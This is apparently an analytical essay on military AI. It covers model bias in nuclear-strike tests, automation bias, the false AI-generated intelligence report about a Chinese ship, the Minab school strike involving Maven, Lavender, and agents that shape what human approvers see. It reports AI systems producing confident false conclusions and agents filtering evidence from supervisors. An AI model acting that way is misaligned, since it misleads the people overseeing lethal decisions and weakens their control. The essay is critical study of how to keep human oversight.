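Companies replace their models faster than researchers can study them. Payne tested a version of Claude Sonnet from May 2025, and when Scale AI presented the nuclear benchmark in December 2026, the models it covered already had successors. The experiments don't show a clear trend from one generation of models to the next, partly because each used a different game.

A small informal test from November 2026 does include newer models. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models to lead a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The models could prevent this only by launching a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Most of the models usually struck, whoever the enemy was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. It struck in 10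 of 12 runs as the United States against China, but never as China against the United States.

These are small numbers from one person's website, and a forced choice between two killings is weak evidence of how a model would handle a crisis with other options. But the pattern is too strong to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same company and generation, did not show it, and Haiku 5.5, another related model, showed only a weaker form. A defence ministry would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own prompts, documents and tools, because it can't rely on tests of an older model or even a closely related one.

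## Does a person who approves a machine's advice control the decision?

A language model that recommends a nuclear strike does no harm if the official who reads the advice rejects it. Governments therefore tend to answer worries about machine advice by promising that a person will approve every important decision. That promise is easy to keep formally, but the person may have no realistic chance of rejecting the advice.

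### What an approver needs

One measure of an approver's control is how many of the machine's wrong recommendations that person would stop. Suppose a system lists a clinic as an enemy command post, and an officer has to approve the strike. The officer needs time to examine the case to stop the strike, but with 40 other targets waiting, the officer may read only the summary.

More time doesn't help if the officer can consult only the file that caused the system's error. The officer needs information from another source, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town, and some understanding of where the system tends to go wrong. An officer who believes that the software checks the age of its photographs has no reason to do so.

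An officer who finds a problem with a machine's recommendation must still have the authority to reject it and be willing to do so. Incentives often discourage this, because an officer who rejects a correct recommendation has to explain that choice alone, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the system, the data and everyone else who signed.

Small weaknesses in these conditions add up. Suppose the officer has an 80% chance of having each of the four (enough time, independent information, an understanding of the system, and the power and will to refuse), and the chances are independent. The officer then stops only 41% of wrong recommendations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and approves the rest. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because a rushed officer also consults fewer sources and feels more pressure to agree. The same officer might stop more than 41% on a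 quiet day and far fewer on the first night of a war.

### Experiments on automation bias

Following a machine's advice can be reasonable. Suppose a system that labels vehicles as hostile or harmless is right 95% of the time, an officer is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 78% of the time. Automation bias is a problem when people defer to a machine that is less accurate than they are, or defer despite good evidence that it is wrong.

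The machine has sometimes been less accurate than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may well be better. But with the 60% figure in the calculation above, the officer would be right in about 78% of disagreements, so always deferring to the machine would make the officer's decisions less accurate.

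Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found both among students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it were less likely to check the instruments and responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without it.

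The largest study in a security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could get advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and how the researchers described the adviser's competence also affected the results.

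This pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to defer. It doesn't prove that a course would have this effect, because Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew and did not assign anyone to training, and knowledgeable people may differ in other ways.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. In two experiments, participants tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images and then decided whether to kill them in a simulation. A robot sometimes disagreed with them at random. In most of these cases, participants changed both their identification and their decision about killing, which made their performance substantially worse.

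No real lives were at stake in the experiments, as in the wargames, and real operations add fatigue, time pressure and superiors who want results. The experiments are good evidence that people often defer to machines when they shouldn't, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often officers do.

### The Chinese ship

The false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 passed through several people before anyone caught it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account depends on four anonymous sources.

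According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

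US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft took off. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

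The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers trust a standard report partly because an analyst normally has to weigh the sources to write one. This report had the usual form, but no analyst had weighed its sources.

The incident is also the best real example of people stopping a mistake that began with AI. They did so by going back to the evidence beneath the report, which gave them independent information that the report's readers lacked. But aircraft were already in the air by then, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the public doesn't know how they discovered the error. People outside the military also don't know how many false reports have gone undetected. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", a judgement about how China would have reacted to the boarding.

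Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on.

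### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Accounts of the death toll differ. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156, including 120 children, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170, most of them students.

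US and Israeli forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence and speed up targeting. Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible for the school strike and that outdated targeting data may have caused it. President Trump had blamed Iran. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

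Officials involved in the unpublished investigation described the failures to Bloomberg, whose report Torpey summarises. US databases listed the compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

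Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes.

Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated images. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

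These accounts can all be true. People mislabeled the site and didn't correct the label, the software passed the label on, and the users relied on the software for a check it apparently didn't do. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude does not seem to have been decisive in choosing the target. So the case is evidence about ordinary data and software more than about language models.

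EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person probably had little control over the decision. Evidence that the building was a school existed but was not in the file. Some users misunderstood what Maven did, and the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

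The shortage of time was partly a choice. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but about 42 people working one 12-hour shift could spend half an hour on each. Torpey reports that the US armed forces' teams responsible for preventing civilian harm had instead shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and that Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. At the same pace, one person could check 24 targets in a 12-hour shift. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

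The building was also a fixed target that reviewers could have checked on any day in the years before the war, so the speed of the opening attack doesn't fully explain the failure. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Lavender

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza raises the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that early in the war, officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army reportedly used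 Lavender this way despite knowing that it had an error rate of up to 10%.

At that pace, an officer would approve 180 names in an hour, and at a 10% error rate about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking whether the target is a man catches few of these errors, since most men wrongly marked as militants would pass.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition. The army's account and the officers' account can both describe the same system, because requiring independent examination doesn't ensure that analysts have time for it. The public evidence isn't enough to establish how closely analysts followed the rule. Establishing this would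 require records of how long they spent on each name, what they consulted and how often they rejected one.

### When an agent frames the question

In all these cases, a person could in principle have traced the error to a particular record or answer. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents built on language models take away more than this ability to trace errors. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic focuses mainly on agents that merge reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield, or that direct forces based on that picture.

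Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful but also weaken human judgement. One is initiative, meaning that an agent can decide when to ask for human input, whereas a conventional program asks at points its developers fixed in advance. The supervisor may therefore never learn that the agent had doubts. If the agent is unsure about a vehicle, for example, it might send another drone to look, or it might recall that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time and go ahead with less confidence than usual.

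Interpretation is the ability to make sense of unstructured and conflicting material. A drone's video might show four vehicles while a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted message implies a different number of trucks. An older system would probably display the sensor reading with the highest reported confidence. An agent can reason about why the reports differ and produce one coherent account. An officer who sees only that account can't tell which evidence the agent discounted, or why.

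Agents are also goal-oriented. If a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", the agent might break this into tasks such as surveillance, identifying threats and planning interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. At each step the agent turns the commander's intention into something more specific, and the commander may not recognise the result.

The remaining feature is dynamic memory, which lets an agent use earlier observations and decisions when assessing new ones. An agent that rated an area low-risk six hours ago might raise the rating because the latest radar data resembles a pattern that came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to a supervisor can therefore produce different recommendations, and the supervisor can't easily tell whether the agent used information the supervisor didn't have or made a mistake.

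Davidovic then proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be an important part of the explanation and justification of what happened. An analogy shows why a final human decision may not be enough. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the suspect. To explain why an innocent person faced trial, we would point to what the police officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the formal decision.

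Davidovic argues that human judgement before deployment doesn't solve this either. Developers and testers do exercise judgement, but an agent that rewrites its own plan can end up so far from their intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. People also can't follow all the agent's steps as they happen. They would need another AI system to monitor the agent, and would then be judging whether the monitor works instead of, for example, whether a building is a school.

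Davidovic holds that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to merge data and manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Because a ban is unrealistic, Davidovic recommends better testing, oversight mechanisms and guardrails that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. Governments should also stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can't work, since relying on it may distract them from measures that could work.

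The argument explains well why a final approval button achieves so little, but it is less convincing as a claim that humans cannot control these agents. The prosecutor was helpless only because nobody else could produce the video. This is why courts let the defence present its own evidence. An officer also doesn't have to follow every step of an agent's reasoning to stop a bad strike. It may be enough to check the one or two facts that would change the decision, such as who uses the building now.

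Human staff also choose what their commander sees. Davidovic could answer that a commander can question staff about what they left out and hold them responsible for it, which is much harder with an agent. That is a reason to make agents keep searchable records, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend preserving readable logs of a system's reasoning. A log helps only if it reflects what drove the recommendation and someone has time to read it.

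Some of this also concerns systems that may not yet exist. Davidovic uses Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, as a model of the work such agents could do, but finds no public evidence that a language model runs it. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the problem will probably become real soon.

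### Can better checks restore control?

People can also make fatal mistakes without AI advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the computer might have saved the passengers.

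Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, but software can also check those assumptions. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The initiative that worries Davidovic might have helped in Minab, where an agent with access to the right systems could have found the analyst's 2019 note.

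Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Torpey reports, citing a person familiar with the work, that these features have already caught some anomalies. This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from one anonymous source, and nobody can say how well the features work without knowing how many errors they missed or how many sound targets they flagged.

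Experiments outside the military offer somewhat better evidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots in a flight simulator an aid that helped them respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. The displayed confidence has to be accurate, however, and a language model that produces confident but false conclusions would make the problem worse.

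Changing when people see a machine's advice can also help them reject it when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people AI advice on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, which suggests that busy officers would look for ways around them.

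Training has had mixed results. In a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but this didn't reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Training may also have to preserve skills that the machine makes redundant. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, which would make it harder for them to spot the machine's mistakes.

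Armed forces could measure control by planting known errors in realistic exercises and counting how many the approving officers catch. If officers caught 20 of 50 false targets, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace, or with half the staff, would show how much those conditions reduce control.

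## Which decisions should a machine be allowed to make alone?

Having a person review a machine's decisions takes time, but the person catches some of the machine's mistakes. Review is usually worth the delay when a government is deciding whether to attack another state, but not when a ship has 30 seconds before a missile hits. Comparing the expected losses with and without review explains why, and helps to sort the cases in between.

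### A rule for delegating

An expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. A state should let a machine decide alone when the expected loss from machine error is below the expected loss from human error plus the cost of delay. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *h* the person's error rate, *C* the cost of a mistake and *D* the cost of waiting for the person, the condition is

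*m* × *C* < *h* × *C* + *D*.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies similar reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. It treats missed faults and false alarms separately and accounts for how likely a fault was to begin with. This matters when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, as in nuclear warning.

Suppose a computer may be infected, and either an AI system or a human analyst must decide whether to disconnect it from the network. The AI system is wrong 5% of the time and the analyst 1%. A mistake causes a loss of 2, because a clerk goes without email for an afternoon, and waiting for the analyst causes a loss of 5, because the infection may spread. The expected loss is 0.1 if the AI system decides and 5.02 if the analyst does, so the state should delegate the decision to the AI system, even though it makes five times as many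 mistakes.

Now suppose the decision is whether to retaliate against a state for a cyberattack. The error rates and the loss from delay are the same, but the loss from a mistake is 10,000 because it means attacking a country that did nothing. The machine's expected loss is 500 and the person's is 105, so a person should decide.

The two cases differ only in the cost of a mistake. With these error rates and this cost of delay, the machine should decide when a mistake costs less than 125, and the person should decide when it costs more. That threshold is the cost of delay (5) divided by the 4-point gap in error rates (0.04).

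The rule doesn't reserve any decision for people permanently. If the machine's error rate in the retaliation case fell below 1.05%, the state should delegate that decision too. If a machine were at least as accurate as a person, the rule would favor delegating to it whatever the stakes, as long as delay did some harm.

The person's error rate must also reflect how people actually work. If an officer only reviews the machine's recommendation and stops 41% of the wrong ones, like the invented officer with four imperfect safeguards, a wrong retaliation gets through 2.95% of the time instead of 1%. The expected loss with a person in the loop then rises from 105 to 300. This is still better than 500, but the officer's approval provides only about half the benefit of a careful human decision.

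### Where the rule breaks down

The answer in the retaliation case depends on whether the machine's error rate is above or below 1.05%, which nobody could determine. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that figure, a developer would need about 285 realistic trials without a mistake. A large network can produce that many security alerts in a week, but no state has faced 285 comparable decisions about retaliation. Simulated decisions are a poor substitute, because small changes in wording altered what language models did in simulated crises.

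Copying a machine also copies its errors. If 1,000 offices receive the same strange signal and each has its own analyst, about ten analysts may wrongly disconnect their offices. If all the offices run one program, a 5% error rate could mean a 5% chance that every office goes offline at once. Suppose the loss from a total outage is 200,000, rather than 2 for each of the 1,000 offices, because no office could cover for another. The program's expected loss is then 10,000, compared with 5,020 for the analysts, so the rule gives the opposite answer from before.

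Something like this happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

A system's error rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often it will fail in cases an enemy has chosen. An intruder who learns which signs make the defender's software automatically isolate a computer can fake those signs on the computers the defender most needs, and the software will then disconnect them. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes three scenarios by the law professor Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous system starts a war by mistake. In one the system has a flaw, in another someone has poisoned it, and in the third it competes with another AI system. In one of Deeks's examples, underwater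 vehicles escalate partly because a machine can't recognize a warning shot as a warning.

Expected harm is also a less reliable guide when a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a wrong retaliation has a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear war, and the harm of a nuclear war is set at 10 million. The expected harm of a mistake then rises from 10,000 to about 110,000, and over 90% of that total comes from two guesses, the 1% and the 10 million. An average is also a sensible guide only for someone who will face a choice many times and survive the mistakes, and a state that loses its cities can't make up for the loss by deciding better later.

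### Five practical criteria

Governments rarely have the numbers the rule requires, but they can usually judge whether a mistake is reversible, whether they would soon learn of it, how bad the worst case is, how much time they have, and how other states would react.

Mistakes do less harm when people can reverse them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter safeguards and clearer lines of authority. A guide by Lenny Zeltser for the training organisation SANS similarly advises security teams to weigh how far the damage from a mistake could spread against how quickly staff can reverse it. In Zeltser's example, an AI agent that removes fraudulent emails can handle routine cases alone if it moves the emails to a quarantine folder, because staff can restore them, but a person should approve each permanent deletion.

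Redesigning the action can therefore help as much as improving the machine. Holding back is also usually easier to reverse than acting. If a drone calls off its own strike because a bus has come into view, little is usually lost, since its operator can order another strike later. A state could therefore give a machine much more freedom to call off an action than to start one.

The worst case deserves separate attention because a good average can hide it. Engineers can sometimes limit it, for example by letting a program disconnect at most 20 computers without human approval. Such a limit would also have solved the problem of the 1,000 offices.

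The main argument for delegating a decision to a machine is that it saves time, but waiting can help. Investigators of a cyberattack know more after a week than after an hour, and a rival may apologise or back down in the meantime. In such cases there is little reason to delegate unless the machine is more accurate than people. Neil Renic, a researcher in military ethics, warns that decisions about war become brittle when states optimise them too far, and recommends leaving enough slack for people to respond to the unexpected.

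People can measure a machine's error rate only if they get clear feedback on its decisions. Staff learn within hours whether a disconnected computer was really infected, so they can count the machine's mistakes and withdraw its authority if it makes too many. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation requires less trust when results are easy to check. A state cannot measure an error rate for a decision it makes once in a generation.

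Other states may also react differently to a machine's mistake than to a person's. In a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Deeks argues that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, so states should hesitate to deploy systems that aren't more accurate than people. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests that a rival might retaliate mainly to punish a state for delegating a lethal decision. If a machine's mistake did twice as much harm as a person's because of such reactions, the machine in the retaliation case would have to be wrong less than 0.53% of the time. But a rival that wanted to avoid war might instead welcome a malfunction as an excuse to let the matter drop.

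### The four test decisions

| | Shooting down a missile | Cutting off a computer | Retaliating for a cyberattack | Launching nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | No | Usually, within hours | Rarely | No |
| Worst case | A crewed aircraft shot down | Vital equipment offline during an attack | War with the wrong state | Nuclear war |
| Time available | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Days to months | Minutes to weeks |
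| Feedback | Fast, from many tests | Fast, from many real cases | Slow and often uncertain | None from real use |
| Effect on other states | Small if the target is a missile | Usually none | Large | Extreme |
| Should a machine decide alone? | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | No | No |

A machine can be allowed to fire missile defences alone, even though firing is irreversible, because the target is usually a weapon and waiting may mean losing the ship. The danger is that it will mistake an aircraft for a missile, as a US Patriot battery did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq when it shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. A machine should therefore fire alone only after people have judged the area dangerous enough to switch it on, and preferably only at objects whose speed and path rule out a crewed aircraft. It should not fire alone at the launcher or at an approaching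 ship, because these have people aboard and are backed by another government, and there is usually more time to decide.

Isolating a computer from its network is the clearest case for delegation to software. The exceptions are machines whose loss could be disastrous, such as the display at an air-defence post, and people can list those in advance. The software should also have no authority outside its own network, because its actions on other networks could be strategic.

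Retaliation meets none of the criteria for a decision that a machine should make alone. Software can help identify the attacker and set out possible responses, but a person should decide who was responsible and how to respond, and should have days to do so if possible.

Nuclear launch is a harder case, because under launch-on-warning a state may have only minutes to decide. If an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real, as in the earlier warning example, firing at once makes sense only if waiting during a real attack is about ten times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A state that waits could lose much of its land-based arsenal, but that could hardly be ten times as bad as a nuclear war. The calculation is very different in a severe crisis, when an alarm is far more likely to be real. But there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which anyone could learn how well a machine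 judges whether a crisis is that severe.

Erskine and Miller find very little support anywhere for handing the launch decision to AI. Benjamin Zala, a contributor to Erskine's report, would also limit what states do with AI-assisted warnings. For example, states could use the warnings to work out how to move forces out of danger, a step they can take in response to a false alarm without starting a war.

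### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

These verdicts treat human judgement as a way to reduce mistakes. Davidovic points out that people also want it to ensure that somebody is responsible, to respect human dignity, and to keep institutions stable. A more accurate machine wouldn't necessarily achieve any of those aims.

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we could justly hold responsible.

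The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted some risk by sending the weapon, as an officer who fires artillery does, but an artillery shell doesn't choose its target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for what it does. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer in a way that we took seriously.

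Sparrow's other premise is that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Deploying such weapons therefore wrongs either the dead or an officer who takes the blame for something the officer couldn't control. Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible themselves.

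*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that a machine can't coherently be said to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If it doesn't really decide, the people who built and sent it seem to be responsible after all. Child soldiers are a counterexample to this argument, because a ten-year-old with a rifle does make decisions, but few people would hold the child fully responsible for them.

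More practical replies accept the responsibility gap and try to fill it. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people and can do so for autonomous weapons. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to legal doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a system does. Sparrow would object that the officer can't control the system, but we often hold people responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't control the result. For example, an officer who sends an untested weapon into a city has done something wrong even before it fires.

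These replies seem to answer most of Sparrow's worry about today's systems, many of which Sparrow accepts are morally similar to artillery. They work less well when responsibility is spread so widely that in practice nobody is held accountable. After the school strike in Minab, for example, the blame could fall on record-keepers, the software's maker or the staff who used it. According to a summary from the Blavatnik School of Government, the philosopher Tom Simpson expects AI advice to shift responsibility for how well forces fight from commanders to the institutions that design, build, authorise and regulate the systems.

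Better records help only partly. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability. A perfect log of the Minab strike would show which record was wrong, but somebody would still have to answer for the strike.

### Who may take a state to war?

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, makes the related argument that responsibility for going to war belongs to a state's political and military leaders and its legislature, and that advice from a machine neither transfers nor reduces that responsibility. Erskine worries that such advice could make war seem more permissible than it is, either because leaders treat the machine as if it could be responsible in their place or because its predictions give them false certainty about whether a war is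 justified.

Erskine and Miller add that a state has to be able to justify a war to its own citizens and to other states. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British inquiry could examine and reassess the government's stated reasons. If an opaque system had made all or most of the decision, the government might not know the reasons for it. Sarah Logan, another contributor to their project, notes that officials normally leave minutes and other documents that investigators can use later.

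Erskine and Miller base their case partly on the claim that language models only predict the next symbol and can't reason or deliberate. That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematics and software that AI systems now produce, but the argument doesn't depend on it. However well a machine reasons, voters can't remove it and a court can't try it. We don't let pollsters appoint the government, even though an opinion poll might measure what voters want more accurately than an election with a low turnout.

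This objection is stronger against machines that start wars than against machines that fight in them. The more accurate judge has a good claim to decide whether an object is a missile, because that is a question of fact. But whether an island is worth 10,000 lives isn't only a question of fact, so a machine could estimate the deaths better than any minister and still have no standing to decide that they were worth it. "Error rate" also has no clear meaning for such a decision.

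### Against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) objects to a type of machine, the fully autonomous agent, rather than a type of decision. It sorts AI systems into five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses which part of a program to run, then which tools to use and how, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

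Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the system can use, so they can block dangerous actions. At the fifth level, they can't list every possible action, so they can't be sure that a guardrail covers them all. Steps that are harmless on their own may also do harm in combination. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit from full autonomy that outweighs these risks. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

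The paper's closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks, but those computers were far below the fifth level of autonomy. By this definition a land mine isn't fully autonomous either, although nobody approves its detonation. The definition measures how open-ended a machine's actions are, which affects how bad the worst case could be but doesn't determine whether a person or the machine makes the decision.

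The claim that there is no clear benefit is also weaker now. Coding agents routinely write and run new programs to solve problems their developers didn't foresee, and a network defender facing a new kind of attack might want one. However, most of these agents work inside restricted environments, and Mitchell and colleagues want to keep limits of that kind. Their argument is most persuasive when applied to an agent that could remove its own limits, and a state has little reason to use such an agent with weapons.

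### The duty to use whatever decides better

Acting on any of these objections could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that in the same campaign, human staff would wrongly strike 40 civilian buildings and a machine would wrongly strike ten. A commander who chose the human staff so that someone could be blamed would be accepting 30 more wrongful strikes. The people inside those buildings would probably rather live than have someone answer for their deaths. Sparrow acknowledges that some critics consider more discriminating weapons morally superior for this reason.

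Kluth (2024), a newspaper columnist, would never trust an algorithm to tell whether people in plain clothes are civilians or combatants, but adds that humans are notoriously bad at it too. If so, a machine's mistakes don't by themselves rule out using it, because humans may do worse. The duty to use the better judge is strong only where tests can show which one is better. That duty also rarely requires removing people entirely. If an officer and a machine make different mistakes and there is time to use both, requiring both to agree before a strike will result in fewer civilians being hit than relying on either alone.

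People already delegate life-and-death decisions to fixed systems, such as a ship's automatic gun or, on some accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system. If these arrangements are acceptable, it may seem arbitrary to object to delegating such decisions to a more intelligent program.

An officer who switches on a gun that fires under a fixed condition can say beforehand what it will do and defend that choice afterwards, whereas a minister who tells an AI agent to "respond proportionately" to attacks can't say whether it will send a protest or disable a power station. Fixed systems can still be unacceptable, even those with a long history. Sparrow objects to both anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.

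### Three positions

Some people want an absolute ban on machines making certain decisions. Jenny Davis, a sociologist who contributed to Erskine's report, recommends prohibiting the automation of decisions to resort to force and keeping high-level experts, not just technicians, at the centre of those decisions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a design rule that a model's output can never directly trigger military force, coercion or any action with strategic consequences.

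The best argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on numbers that people can get wrong or adjust under pressure. In a crisis, an official who wants to use a system can always find a reason to lower its risk score. A flat ban is harder to weaken, and its defenders don't have to prove that a particular machine is inaccurate. Its weakness is that its scope is hard to set. Read literally, the design rule would stop a model from firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile. A workable ban has to be narrow, covering choices such as nuclear launch or an attack on another state, so most decisions would still need some other principle.

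Supporters of autonomy graded by risk try to supply that principle. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the meaning of the instructions, has evidence to support it, follows the required procedures and complies with the institution's rules. The agent must ask before taking an action at the edge of the envelope. If an action is outside the envelope, the agent must refer the matter to a higher authority or do nothing. More severe actions require more confidence that all four conditions hold.

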